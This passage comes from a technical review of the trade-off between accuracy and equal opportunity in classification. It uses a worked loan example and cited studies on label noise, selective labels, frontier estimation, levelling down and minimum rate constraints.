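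They are wrong to take these conditions as a guarantee that the Bayes classifier has no gap. If half of one group has q = 0.9 and half has q = 0.1, while the other group is split evenly between 0.6 and 0.4, both base rates are 0.5 and the Bayes classifier accepts half of each group, but its true positive rates are 0.9 and 0.6. The extension needs equal true positive rates as a further assumption.

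For populations with many applicants near one half, Sharma and Deshpande allow the classifier to pass uncertain cases to a human at a fixed penalty. If the best such classifier has no gap, the same two inequalities guarantee the right decision for everyone it doesn't pass on. It may pass on many people. With a penalty of 0.2 per case, it would pass on 300 of the 1,000 people in the loan example.

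Errors that depend on the features are more serious, because the repayers on record are no longer a fair sample. In the example where each group is split between q = 0.8 and q = 0.2, suppose the records mislabel half of the repayers in group 1's stronger half and none in its weaker half. That is still 40% of the group's repayers, but the recorded probabilities are now 0.4 and 0.2. The Bayes classifier's true positive rate in group 1 appears to be 0.67, but it is really 0.8.

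The lender closes this imaginary gap by refusing one sixth of the strong applicants in group 0. Its true accuracy is 0.775, which is still higher than the 0.65 it would get without the constraint, but there is now a real gap of 0.13 in favour of group 1 that doesn't appear in the records. If the records mislabelled 80% of the stronger half's repayers, that half's recorded repayment probability would be 0.16, below the weaker half's 0.2, and the lender would rank the applicants in the wrong order.

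Blum and Stangl defend their assumption of equal base rates by pointing to offences that different groups commit at about the same rate but are arrested for at very different rates. This is a reasonable case for equal base rates but a weaker one for random errors, since the chance of arrest probably depends on where someone lives and how often police have stopped them before, and the features may well include both.

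The same process may also damage the records repeatedly, for example if each round of decisions supplies the data for the next. If each round mislabels 40% of the repayers who are still correctly labelled, the total mislabelled reaches 64% after two rounds and 78% after three, which is above the 75% limit in the example.

### Outcomes seen only for accepted people

Selective labels are outcomes that a decision-maker sees only for the people it accepts. They make the true positive rate impossible to compute from the records alone. A lender, for example, knows how many accepted applicants repaid, which is the numerator, but the denominator also includes refused applicants who would have repaid, and the lender doesn't know how many there are. If it leaves out refused applicants, every repayer it counts is someone it accepted, so the rate is 1 in both groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective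 Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) states formally that the opportunity gap among accepted people is always zero, whatever the true gap.

The records alone can leave a wide range of possible true positive rates. Under the Bayes classifier in the loan example, the lender sees 120 repayers in group 0 and 320 in group 1. It has refused 300 people in group 0 and 100 in group 1, and any number of them, from none to all, might have repaid. Group 0's true positive rate could therefore be anything from 0.29 to 1, and group 1's anything from 0.76 to 1. The actual gap is 0.222, but from the records alone it could be anywhere between −0.24 and 0.71.

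If the lender predicts the missing outcomes by assuming that refused people in each group would repay as often as accepted ones, it unintentionally replaces equal opportunity with demographic parity. Suppose accepted people repay 60% of the time in group 0 and 80% in group 1, and the lender assumes the same rates for those it refused. The estimated true positive rates are then 0.4 and 0.8, which are just the shares of each group that the lender accepts.

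Valdrighi and colleagues give a formula for the distortion in each group:

estimated TPR = true TPR × (1 − refusal rate × e / s),

where e is the average amount by which the lender overestimates refused applicants' chances of repaying, and s is the share of the group that it counts as repayers, predictions included. In this example e is 0.4 in both groups. The formula multiplies group 1's rate by 0.9 but group 0's by 0.6, mainly because the lender refuses 60% of group 0 and only 20% of group 1. Equally good predictions can therefore still give a misleading gap if the lender refuses one group more often.

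They also derive conditions that guarantee a small true gap. To keep the true gap within 0.05, these conditions require that the estimated gap be at most 0.025 and that the distortions in the two groups differ by no more than 0.025. Both limits become stricter as the distortions grow.

### Learning about refused applicants

The lender can't directly check its predictions for people it refused. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate the errors from people with similar features who were accepted, giving more weight to those who had a low chance of acceptance. This requires overlap, meaning that every kind of applicant the lender might refuse must have had some chance of acceptance under its current or earlier rules.

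In the loan example, the lender could accept one in ten of the low types by lottery. It would then see about six repayers among 30 people from 0-low and about four among ten from 1-low. Counting each repayer as ten gives the correct totals of 60 and 40. The lottery would lower accuracy from 0.74 to 0.72, and the estimates would be rough. The estimate for 0-low could easily be 40 or 80 by chance.

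Valdrighi and colleagues tested their method, SELLF, in a simulated loan market where applicants had credit scores from 1 to 10. A score rose by one when the applicant repaid and fell by one when they defaulted, so earlier lending decisions affected later applicants. The lender started with 1,000 units, earned 0.2 on each repaid loan and lost 0.8 on each default. The target was a gap of at most 0.05.

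| Method | Outcomes used to measure the gap | Average true gap | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | none | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| Three earlier methods | accepted people | 0.30 to 0.41 | 1,627 to 1,630 |
| One of these three, given every true outcome | everyone | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| SELLF | accepted people and predictions | 0.03 | 1,246 |
| SELLF, refusing the least promising outright | accepted people and predictions | 0.05 | 1,326 |

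The three earlier methods behaved much like the profit-only lender, as the theory predicts, because the gap they were designed to reduce was always zero. SELLF met the target, but its gain over the starting 1,000 units was about 60% smaller than the profit-only lender's. The last row suggests the method can tolerate some lack of overlap. These results come from a simulation with one feature and simple dynamics. A real lender would also have to bear the losses while the method learned.

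Overlap isn't enough to calculate the fairness-accuracy frontier if loan officers use information that isn't on the form, such as their impression from an interview. Accepted and refused people whose forms are identical may then have different chances of repaying. Liu and colleagues show that the frontier can be calculated from the records if there is overlap and if, among people with the same features, being accepted carries no further information about the outcome. Otherwise, many frontiers may fit the same records.

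Even when some outcomes are missing, a regulator can sometimes prove that a rule is worse than it needs to be. Liu and colleagues assume that the current rule decided correctly in every case where the outcome is missing. If another rule is still more accurate for both groups, without a larger difference in acceptance rates, it is better whatever the missing outcomes are. The proof works for demographic parity because acceptance rates don't depend on outcomes. For equal opportunity, the missing outcomes also affect the fairness measure, and Liu and colleagues don't cover that case.

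New York City assigns defendants to bail judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Lenient judges release more of them, so their cases reveal more outcomes. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Dobbie, Arnold and Hull (2021) used the pattern across judges to estimate what would happen if judges released everyone. In the working-paper version, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) found that an algorithm recommended release for white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, although its training data didn't include race. This comparison covers defendants with either outcome, so it is closer to equalized odds than to equal opportunity.

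In a later study, *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) built algorithms without this disparity. The algorithms were also more accurate, because the same method corrected for the missing outcomes. Unlike the recovery theorem, this result comes from real cases, though it depends on an assignment system that few lenders have.

### Is the trade-off an artefact of the data?

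Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, go further and argue that it is a mistake to measure accuracy on biased data at all. They assume that the recorded outcomes are correct and attribute the bias to the features. On their account, accuracy and equal opportunity don't conflict with respect to people's true abilities, but test scores and other recorded features measure those abilities less well in the disadvantaged group, so that group's successful and unsuccessful members are harder to tell apart.

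In their example, half of each group succeeds. Successful people score 4 on average in both groups, while unsuccessful people average 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 around each of these averages. The most accurate cut-offs are 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group, which give true positive rates of 0.977 and 0.933. Lowering the disadvantaged group's cut-off to 2 makes the true positive rates equal but reduces accuracy in that group from 0.933 to 0.909.

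Dutta and colleagues then replace the group's data with an ideal version in which unsuccessful people average 0. A cut-off of 2 is now the most accurate, at 0.977, and there is no gap. They prove that such data always exist, though the proof uses an approximation to error rates. In their view, the conflict between fairness and accuracy disappears when accuracy is measured on these data.

The proof doesn't show that the original data were biased. If ideal data can always be found, finding them is no evidence about what went wrong in a particular case. There is also more than one ideal version of the data. Dutta and colleagues suggest choosing the one closest to the original, but that may not be the true one. Among the people who actually apply, the lower cut-off raises the share of unsuccessful people accepted in the disadvantaged group from 7% to 16%, and the paper assumes that their outcomes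 are recorded correctly. Equal opportunity improved decisions about the same people in the mislabelling example, but here, as with the edited data discussed earlier, the improvement applies only to an altered population.

Dutta and colleagues make a better case for collecting more information. They confirm that a new feature helps only if it changes q for some people, as in the earlier examples. Their example adds a second score for the disadvantaged group, on which successful people average 2 and unsuccessful people 1. The best accuracy in that group rises from 0.933 to 0.943, and the gap between the best classifiers shrinks from 0.044 to 0.034. They acknowledge the objection that extra tests burden people who are already worse off, but reply that applicants often want the chance to show more than a form can, and that a lender can collect the extra information from everyone.

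## How large is the conflict in real data?

So far, the accuracy lost to equal opportunity has been calculated for populations in which every q is known. In a real population, comparing two trained classifiers shows how those two perform, but not how much accuracy the best possible classifier would lose by closing the gap.

### Estimating the limit from probabilities alone

In November 2026, Sharma and colleagues published a way to estimate this limit from soft labels. A soft label is a person's probability of success, q, rather than their recorded outcome. The method needs only each person's soft label and group, with no features or trained classifier, because each point on the frontier comes from one cut-off on q per group.

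The method divides the people into two samples. It uses the first to calculate, for each group, the share of all people who are in that group and have the positive outcome, which the cut-off formula requires. It uses the second to measure the error and gap that result from any pair of cut-offs. The search starts at λ = 0, the Bayes classifier, and stops there if the gap is small enough. Otherwise it tries the midpoint of λ's possible range, keeps the half that must contain the answer, and repeats.

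In the earlier example with smoothly spread success probabilities, the Bayes classifier has a gap of 0.125 and λ can be at most 1/3. The first guess, 1/6, gives cut-offs of 0.375 and 0.667 and a gap of −0.156, so it overcorrects. The second guess, 1/12, gives a gap of −0.003 and an accuracy of 0.745. Each guess also adds a point to the estimated frontier. (The pseudocode in the paper moves λ the wrong way after each guess, apparently because two updates are swapped.)

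Sharma and colleagues prove that the estimated error and gap approach the true values as the samples grow, provided λ is fixed in advance. They acknowledge that the search breaks this condition, because its choice of each λ depends on the data, and that a fixed grid of values would satisfy it.

They tested the method on three kinds of soft label:

- Synthetic data with 100 normally distributed features, for which they could calculate q exactly.
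- CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs that about 50 people each had labelled. The soft label is the share of people who chose a category such as "animal", and a second way of sorting the categories stands in for group membership.
- Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. No standard fairness dataset comes with soft labels, so they used the predictions of a logistic regression.

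For equal opportunity, they compared their frontier with those of three existing methods. Theirs had the lowest error on all three datasets and varied least over five runs. Many of the existing methods were less accurate than the Bayes classifier even when the fairness limit was too loose to matter. Some of the accuracy loss that seems to come from fairness in such comparisons may therefore come from poor training.

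On Adult, however, the estimated limit is only as accurate as the logistic regression. A better model could find distinctions that the regression missed and beat the limit. The estimated minimum error can also be too low. Suppose everyone's true q is 0.6, but a noisy model gives half of them 0.8 and the other half 0.4. The estimate is then (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3, although no classifier can have an error below 0.4.

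### How close existing methods come

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, had earlier used a limit of this kind to divide unfairness into two parts. Aleatoric discrimination is inherent in the data, so no choice of method can remove it. Epistemic discrimination comes from how people build the model. Suppose a lender in the loan example closes the gap with a classifier whose accuracy is 0.65. The best classifier with zero gap has an accuracy of 0.68, and the Bayes classifier has 0.74. A better method could recover 0.03 of the lost accuracy, but only better data could recover the other 0.06.

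Wang and colleagues measured fairness by equalized odds, not equal opportunity. With two groups and two outcomes, a classifier's accuracy and fairness then depend on four numbers, the true and false positive rates in each group. It is hard to know which combinations of these rates a classifier can achieve with the available features. To work this out, they used a 1950s theorem by David Blackwell about when one source of information is more useful than another. Their algorithm finds the most accurate combination that meets the fairness requirement and checks whether some classifier could produce it. If none could, the algorithm adds the condition that the combination violates most and tries again. Without these checks, the estimated maximum accuracy was close to perfect however strict the fairness requirement was.

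This gives an upper bound on accuracy, while any existing method gives a lower bound. On Adult and the COMPAS data, two existing methods came very close to the upper bound. Wang and colleagues concluded that developing more methods for such clean data has diminishing returns. Because equal opportunity is the weaker requirement, it can't reduce accuracy by more at the same tolerance.

Wang and colleagues trained the classifiers on the whole dataset and drew the test cases from the same data to exclude errors caused by small samples. A real lender would face such errors, so the small distance from the limit reflects what a lender could expect with plenty of data.

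They also tested what happens when one group's data are worse. They erased each feature with a probability of 10%, 50% or 70% for women in Adult and African-American defendants in COMPAS, and always 10% for everyone else. They then filled each blank with the feature's most common value. As more data went missing for one group, both the limit and the accuracy of the fairness method they tested fell. This is a real-data version of the example in which the lender can't tell strong applicants from weak ones in group 0.

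### A small cost compared with what?

Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, estimated how much accuracy is lost by equalising true positive rates. They studied the Rashomon set, the set of all classifiers whose accuracy is within some margin of the best. They estimated q for each person with logistic regression, started from the Bayes classifier, and then changed the decisions that narrowed the gap in true positive rates most per unit of accuracy lost. For a finite set of people, the resulting gap is within roughly one person's decision of the smallest possible gap.

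Besides Adult, Dai and colleagues used German Credit, with 1,000 borrowers, and Heritage Health, with about 184,000 patients. The groups were men and women in the first two datasets and people below and above about 60 in the third. The accuracy losses in the next table are for equal positive prediction rates (demographic parity). Dai and colleagues describe their plots for true and false positive rates as very similar. The false positive rates matter here because the "positive" outcome in German Credit is being a bad risk, so equal opportunity for good risks means equal false positive rates.

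I worked out the accuracy of the better constant rule from the base rates they report.

| Dataset | Better constant rule | Logistic regression | Gain from using the features | Cost of closing the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 70.0% | 73.7% | 3.7 points | under 0.5 points |
| Adult | 75.5% | 84.4% | 8.9 points | just over 2 points |
| Heritage Health | 85.8% | 86.2% | 0.4 points | under 0.5 points |

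On Heritage Health, a classifier that predicts no hospital stay for anyone is within half a point of the best classifier's accuracy. Like any constant rule, it has no equal opportunity gap, so closing the gap never had to lower accuracy by more than that. Such a small loss is still compatible with total conflict, where closing the gap removes all the accuracy gained from using the features. On German Credit, the loss is at most about one seventh of that gain, and on Adult it is about a quarter.

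Dai and colleagues repeated the analysis with XGBoost, a more flexible model, and found no notable differences in the fairness results. XGBoost's accuracy on Heritage Health was 88.8%, three points above the constant rule's, so a small loss of accuracy would be more informative there. But its accuracy on German Credit was 69.4%, slightly worse than the constant rule's. I would trust the German Credit probabilities from logistic regression more, though 1,000 people are not many for estimating either model's probabilities.

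A small loss of accuracy can also involve changing many people's decisions. On German Credit, demographic parity lowered accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points, or four extra mistakes per 1,000 people. The classifier changed the decision for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men, about 59 people in all. Changing the decision for someone with success probability q adds |2q − 1| expected mistakes, so the loss was small because these people's probabilities must have been only about 0.03 from one half on average. In the loan example, by contrast, everyone's q is at least 0.1 from one half, and closing the gap lowers accuracy by six points.

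Keeping the accuracy loss small also depends on searching for fairness directly. Classifiers drawn at random from the Rashomon set were much less fair than the fairest one at the same accuracy. On German Credit, picking the fairest of 40 random classifiers, with a two-point loss in accuracy allowed, would be expected to reduce the difference in positive prediction rates by 46%. The direct search eliminated the difference with an accuracy loss of less than half a point. However, a company using ordinary training might not find the same classifier, because Dai and colleagues allowed any assignment of decisions to people, including ones that no standard model would produce.

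### Selecting a fixed number of people

Public agencies often have a fixed number of places to fill. A school with tutors for 50 students, for example, may want to find the 50 who most need help. The usual measure of success is then precision, the share of selected people who have the outcome in question, rather than accuracy over everyone.

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani studied four problems of this kind in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2021). *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) reports that their method equalised false negative rates without reducing precision. Equalising false negative rates also equalises true positive rates, which is equal opportunity. They suggested that the loss of precision was negligible because the number of places was limited.

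The example of total conflict with 800 applicants supports this explanation. Suppose the lender there has money for only 200 loans.

| How the lender picks 200 people | From group 0 | From group 1 | Repayers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest q | 0 | 200 | 160 | 0.52 |
| Highest q within each group, with zero gap | 84 | 116 | 156 | 0 |
| Lottery | 100 | 100 | 130 | 0 |

Under equal opportunity, the lender now finds only four fewer repayers, and precision falls from 80% to 78%. The applicants and their success probabilities are the same as before, but the lender can no longer accept everyone, so the alternative to using the forms is a lottery. Choosing the most promising people in each group always finds more repayers than a lottery does, unless everyone within each group has the same q. Total conflict, where the lender does no better than a lottery, is therefore almost impossible.

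Bell and colleagues asked a related question about the older impossibility theorems, which require exact equality. They pointed out that practitioners often accept differences of a few percentage points. For false positive rate, false negative rate and accuracy, they derived a formula for how much room a tolerance creates. If base rates differ by d and each measure may differ by up to t, with t no more than d/2, then the share of all pairs of error rates that remains possible is

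4t/d − 4t²/d².

When base rates differ by 20 points, a tolerance of two points leaves 36% of the pairs and a tolerance of five points leaves 75%. Exact equality leaves only a line, which has no area. The formula identifies pairs that are arithmetically consistent, but a classifier may not be able to achieve all of them with the available features.

They then turned to five real datasets and replaced accuracy with precision. For each dataset they searched for a set of k people whose selection would keep all three measures within tolerance across groups, with 30% of the selected people being false positives. Only 3 of the 32 combinations of outcome and group attribute had no workable k. These are some of their results:

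| Outcome | Groups | Base rates | Share of people selected that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default in Taiwan | women, men | 20.9%, 24.2% | any |
| Travel time in New York State | four racial groups | 48.5% to 69.2% | 5% to 55% |
| Diabetes in Bangladesh | women, men | 90.1%, 44.8% | 5% to 10% |
| German exam in Ukraine | rural, urban | 27.0%, 8.6% | none |

But the search used the recorded outcomes, which a lender or school doesn't have when it decides. Bell and colleagues say they showed that suitable selections exist but left open how to find them. Knowing the outcomes makes a large difference. Suppose there are two groups of 500, with q = 0.4 throughout group 0 and q = 0.6 throughout group 1. Someone who knew the outcomes could select 28 repayers and 12 defaulters from group 0, and 42 repayers and 18 defaulters from group 1. Precision is then 70% and the true positive rate 14% in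 both groups, and the false positive rates of 4% and 9% are within five points of each other. A lender who knows only each person's group would have to pick 50 of the 100 from each group to equalise the true positive rates, and precision would be 40% in group 0 and 60% in group 1.

The example also shows why small selections pass such tests more easily. When a lender selects only a tenth of the applicants, most of the rates are low, so they can't differ by many percentage points. But defaulters in group 1 are more than twice as likely to be selected as those in group 0.

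Allowing a tolerance eases the conflict between accuracy and equal opportunity less than it eases the conflicts in the older theorems. In the example with 800 applicants, even allowing a gap of 0.1 raised accuracy by less than a percentage point.

### When accuracy and fairness improve together

A decision-maker has to trade accuracy against fairness only when already on the frontier. Anyone else can improve both, and Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) found in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* that room to do so is common in US property tax. Counties estimate each home's value and tax the owner in proportion to it. These estimates tend to be too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay a larger share of their home's value in tax.

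The fairness measure here is regressivity rather than equal opportunity, and the task is to predict a price, not to accept or refuse people. One version of the measure divides the average ratio of assessed value to sale price by the ratio of total assessed value to total sale price. Suppose a home that sells for $100,000 is assessed at $120,000, and one that sells for $300,000 is assessed at $270,000. The average ratio is 1.05 and the ratio of the totals is 0.975, which gives 1.08. A result above 1.03 counts as regressive.

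Smith and colleagues used 26 million property sales from 2018 to 2023, covering 95% of US counties. In one experiment, they compared a simple model that used three features of each property with one that used up to twelve more. In another, they added Census data about each neighbourhood to the counties' existing assessments.

| Information added | Counties tested | Significant change in both accuracy and fairness | Both improved |
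|---|---|---|---|
| More features of the property | 2,059 | 908 | 907 |
| Census data on the neighbourhood | 1,619 | 238 | 229 |

The gains are plausible because an assessor who knows little about a home will guess a value close to the local average, which is too high for a cheap home and too low for an expensive one. Better information spreads the estimates out, which reduces both error and regressivity. However, most counties in both experiments showed no significant change in the two measures together, so the 99.9% and 96% success rates apply to a minority of counties.

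Appeals can make property tax assessments more accurate but less fair. Successful appeals correct real mistakes, but mostly for the rich, so they can make assessments more regressive. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth.

Smith and colleagues limit their conclusion to the methods that counties use now, and say that trade-offs may be more common where assessors are already close to the frontier. The experiments changed the information the models were given and didn't require them to be fair, so they provide little evidence about how much accuracy a county that already used all the available data would lose under a fairness requirement.

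### Does total conflict occur in real data?

None of these studies tests directly for total conflict, but it looks unlikely on the Adult dataset when the groups are men and women. When Dai and colleagues closed the gap in positive prediction rates, accuracy was about 82%, well above the constant rule's 75.5%. Their results for true positive rates were very similar.

Sharma and colleagues' frontier for Adult can't settle the question, because their theory assumes that both groups include people with q above one half. Most people in Adult earn less than $50,000, so refusing everyone is the better constant rule. The exact test showed that, in that case, having people above one half in both groups rules out total conflict. The assumption is reasonable for Adult, but it would exclude the cases in which total conflict could arise.

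Those cases are most likely where the outcome is rare and hard to predict, as hospital stays are in Heritage Health. If the model gives hardly anyone in one group a probability above one half, the most accurate classifier with zero gap may be barely better than predicting the same outcome for everyone. The loss in percentage points would be tiny because the model had little accuracy to lose beyond that of a constant prediction. A study that reported the accuracy of the better constant rule next to the accuracy lost to fairness would let readers distinguish such a case from a classifier that is both fair and useful.

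## How should a fairness target be chosen for a classifier in use?

The results so far take the outcome, the costs of mistakes and the form as given. A lender with a classifier in use has to settle all three before it chooses a fairness target, because each of them changes what is feasible. A sensible order is to

1. establish what the outcome records, and for whom
2. replace accuracy with the real cost of each mistake
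3. estimate the feasible region under those costs
4. test for total conflict
5. fix the target.

The outcome should be considered first because wrong or missing records can distort both the measured gap between groups and the measured loss of accuracy from closing it. When they do, better records may help more than a better algorithm.

A lender that leaves the choice of target until last may pick whichever one reduces accuracy least. Defrance and De Bie (2025) argue in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions* that choosing a fairness definition is an ethical decision that shouldn't depend on performance, although poor performance may rule some definitions out. Before estimating anything, a lender can therefore write down which harm it is worried about and why.

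### The loan example with real costs

Suppose the records are sound, and a repaid loan earns 1 unit while a default loses 2. A loan then breaks even at q = 2/3, so only the 400 people in 1-high are worth accepting. The lender gains 320 − 160 = 160 units per 1,000 applicants. It now refuses everyone in group 0, so the opportunity gap is 0.889, compared with 0.222 when both mistakes cost the same. Accuracy counts both mistakes equally, so a lender that chose its fairness target from the accuracy figures would have chosen it for the wrong classifier.

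The cut-off of 2/3 is within the range (0.30 to 0.72) where some rule satisfying equal opportunity does better than a constant rule, so there is no total conflict. The next table gives the most profitable rule under each of several targets. The four-fifths rule, from US employment guidelines of 1978, requires each group's acceptance rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's.

| Target | TPR in group 0 | TPR in group 1 | Net gain |
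|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.889 | 160 |
| TPR of at least 2/3 in each group | 0.667 | 0.889 | 120 |
| Opportunity gap of at most 0.1 | 0.667 | 0.767 | 98 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.667 | 0.667 | 80 |
| Four-fifths rule | 0.667 | 0.556 | 60 |
| Demographic parity | 0.667 | 0.444 | 40 |
| Equalized odds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By giving up the first 40 units of profit, the lender can make loans to everyone in 0-high, 120 of whom repay. After that, each stricter target reduces lending to group 1 without increasing lending to group 0. Under equalized odds, the lender's best option is to refuse everyone, so this criterion is in total conflict with profit even though equal opportunity isn't.

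### Levelling down

If both kinds of mistake count equally, the most accurate way to reach equality in the loan example is for the lender to refuse 100 people in 1-high and change nothing for group 0. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, which means making the better-off group worse off without benefiting the other.

Criteria such as equal opportunity limit the difference between two groups' rates but don't set their level, so a classifier can satisfy them with both rates at 90% or both at 10%. Developers then commonly choose the most accurate classifier that complies, which usually means rejecting some people near the cut-off in the better-off group.

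Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, on the Adult census data. Enforcing equal opportunity raised the true positive rate for women and lowered it for men. They also cite a computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap between groups but lowered the average true positive rate in every group. The gap alone doesn't show these falls, so a lender should publish each group's true positive rate before and after the correction.

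The case against levelling down is strongest in medicine. In one example, a system that predicts lung cancer misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The hospital first flags more Black patients as high-risk, accepting some false alarms, until any further change would reduce accuracy too much. It could close the remaining gap by relabelling some high-risk white patients as low-risk, but this would only make it miss more cancers.

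Philosophers have long objected to strict egalitarianism, the view that equality is the only thing that matters in a distribution. Mittelstadt and colleagues repeat an example about a lifeboat that will sink unless one of its three passengers goes overboard. If all three drown, they are equally badly off, but hardly anyone would prefer that. The objection rests on the idea that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone.

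One egalitarian reply is that equality is good in itself, so levelling down improves the situation in one respect even when it makes things worse overall. Most egalitarians also value welfare, so they can accept this without recommending that anyone close the gap by refusing good applicants. The reply explains why the gap may still be regrettable, but it doesn't justify the 100 refusals.

Another reply is that taking something from the better-off can help others indirectly. In 2004, Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the state's law on same-sex marriage was in dispute, and many gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. Both places treated everyone equally by withdrawing a benefit, but only Benton County did so to help extend it. A developer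 might withhold an accurate model until it works for both groups. That could be a good reason to withhold it temporarily, but a lender that permanently refuses 100 good applicants has no plan to extend loans to more people later.

The objection also assumes that the refusals benefit no one else. If the lender could fund only 600 loans, refusing 100 people in 1-high would free money for 100 others, which is redistribution rather than levelling down. Group 0 might also gain if both groups were bidding for the same houses and fewer loans to group 1 held prices down. A lender that relied on either argument would need evidence for it. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that levelling down can rarely be justified in machine learning, partly because developers seldom collect such evidence.

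### A minimum rate for every group

As an alternative, they propose minimum rate constraints, which require each group's rate to reach a set level but don't limit the difference between groups. The lender then can't get closer to compliance by lowering group 1's rate. On the Adult dataset, they required a minimum rate of positive predictions and gradually raised it. The rate for women rose until it reached the rate for men, and then both rose together. They report similar behaviour for true positive rates, but the data contained too few positive outcomes for a clear plot. All these results come from the data used to fit the rules.

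A minimum usually lowers accuracy more than equality does for the same reduction in the gap. How much more depends on the population. Closing the whole gap without levelling down lowers accuracy by an extra six percentage points in the loan example with equal costs, but by less than one extra point in the earlier example with smoothly spread success probabilities.

The lender still has to choose the level. With defaults costing twice as much as repaid loans earn, these are the results:

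| Minimum TPR | Net gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 130 |
| 0.667 | 120 |
| 0.8 | −48 |

If the minimum is above 2/3, the lender has to accept people in 0-low, four in five of whom default. It loses money once the minimum passes about 0.76. Defaulting may also hurt the borrowers, a harm the true positive rate doesn't measure. A minimum of 2/3 therefore seems the best target for this lender, unless it has a specific reason to care about the remaining difference of 0.222.

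### Options when the conflict is total

If a default costs three times as much as a repaid loan earns, the break-even probability of repayment rises to 0.75, and equal opportunity is in total conflict with profit. Lotteries don't help, because the test for total conflict already allows them. Demographic parity doesn't help either, because the most profitable rule that satisfies it is also to refuse everyone.

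Better information may help. Suppose a new question identifies 50 people in 0-low who have q = 0.8, leaving 250 with q = 0.08.

| Option | Loans in group 0 | Loans in group 1 | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target | 0 | 400 | 80 |
| Zero gap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap of at most 0.1 | 0 | 45 | 9 |
| TPR of at least 0.25 in each group | 75 | 400 | 35 |
| New question, zero gap | 50 | 100 | 30 |
| New question, TPR of at least 0.25 in each group | 58 | 400 | 85 |

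The usual compromise of permitting a gap of 0.1 works poorly here because the lender uses the whole allowance to make 45 loans to group 1 and none to group 0. A minimum rate of 0.25 gives both groups more loans and earns the lender more. The new question removes the total conflict because each group now contains people above the break-even point. With both the new question and the minimum rate, the lender is slightly better off than it was with the old form and no target, provided that asking the question costs less than 5 units.

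The minimum rate requires the lender to make some loans at an expected loss, and refusing everyone would not comply. But under equal opportunity, a lender that dislikes the terms can comply by leaving the market.

### Combining equal opportunity with other criteria

A lender may want more than one kind of equality. Defrance and De Bie worked out which of seven common fairness definitions can hold together when base rates differ between groups. They found 12 compatible sets to which none of the remaining definitions can be added, and equal opportunity belongs to four of them. The consequences in the table follow from the definitions.

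| Criteria added to equal opportunity | Consequence when base rates differ |
|---|---|
| Equal acceptance rates and equal false positive rates | Decisions are unrelated to outcomes |
| Equal false positive rates and equal accuracy | The share of defaulters refused must equal the TPR |
| Equal repayment rates among accepted people, and equal ratios of wrong refusals to wrong acceptances | Both groups have the same number of accepted defaulters per repayer |
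| Equal repayment rates among refused people | Both groups have the same number of refused defaulters per repayer |

The last row can require a lender to accept most of the defaulters in one group. In the loan example, group 1 has 140 defaulters and 360 repayers. Even if the lender refused all 140 defaulters, it could refuse at most 70 of the 320 defaulters in group 0 and would have to accept the other 250.

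Defrance and De Bie count a combination as possible if the arithmetic allows it over a range of rates and base rates, even when the resulting decisions are useless, as in the first row. They don't ask whether a lender's information is good enough to produce the required decisions. A lender can therefore use their catalogue to rule out combinations, but still has to estimate its own feasible region for those that remain.

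Allowing small differences makes more combinations feasible. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, let the user set a separate tolerance for each criterion. Their method starts from the ROC region that an existing classifier can reach in each group, then finds the pair of rates per group with the lowest loss. Demographic parity and equalized odds are linear in these rates, so this is a routine linear program. The repayment rate among accepted people is a ratio, which makes the problem harder. They handle it by fixing a central value m and requiring each group's ratio to be within half the tolerance δ of it. For a group with base rate π, the lower limit becomes

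π × TPR ≥ (m − δ/2) × (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

which is linear once m is fixed, and the method tries a range of values for m. On COMPAS and census income data, they report that the method met tolerances for demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together, with few changed decisions and nearly the smallest possible loss of accuracy.

### Equal meaning for each decision

Someone who thinks fairness should follow probabilities rather than outcomes may prefer that a decision mean the same thing in both groups. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, require the two groups to have equal repayment rates among accepted people and also among refused people. A single cut-off generally doesn't meet this requirement, even with perfectly calibrated scores, because accepted people in one group can be further above the cut-off on average than those in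 the other.

For each group, they plot every attainable pair of these two repayment rates, which together form a region. A shared target has to lie where the groups' regions overlap. Their algorithm follows the edge of this overlap to find the best classifier, which usually has to make some decisions at random in at least one group.

In the loan example the regions don't overlap. Group 1's overall repayment rate of 72% is an average of the rates among its accepted and refused members, so one of those rates must be at least 72%. In group 0 neither rate can exceed 60%, because no member has a q above 60%. The lender could comply only by giving everyone in at least one group the same answer.

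The regions overlap for US credit scores, and the loss of accuracy looks small. Accuracy fell from 0.8819 to 0.8676 when Benger and Ligett imposed the criterion across white and Black borrowers.

| | Repaid among accepted, white | Repaid among accepted, Black | Repaid among refused, white | Repaid among refused, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate rule | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Rule with equal rates | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

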